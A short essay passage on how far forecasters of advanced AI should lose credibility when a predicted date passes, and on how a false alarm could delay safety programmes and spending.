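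Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 50% chance that AI will outdo top experts before 2028, which is about the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and the other gives 5%. If AI hasn't done so by then, the probability that the first forecaster has the better model falls from 50% to about 34%. If the first forecaster had said 90%, that probability would fall to about 10%. Forecasters who give honest odds should lose some trust when the event doesn't happen, but not most of it.

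In practice, many people hear only the year in a forecast. If that year passes without advanced AI, legislators might shelve a five-year safety programme in 2028 and restart it in 2033. If advanced AI then arrived in 2034, the programme would be four years late, whereas on its original schedule it would have been ready a year early. The false alarm would have led people to ignore a later warning that was correct.

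The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdown, so a slowdown would make its forecasts harder to judge. Critics could fairly complain that such a forecast can never be proved wrong. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by also predicting things people can check sooner, such as how much AI will speed up research by a given month.

Sceptics can lose credibility in the same way, as El Louadi's claim about acceleration shows. People who argue for safety work can reduce this risk by relying less on a particular date. On Jones's figures, if the danger is 20 years away instead of 5, the best level of yearly spending falls from 16.9% of GDP to 10.2%, so someone who used those figures to argue for safety spending in 2026 could still do so in 2028.
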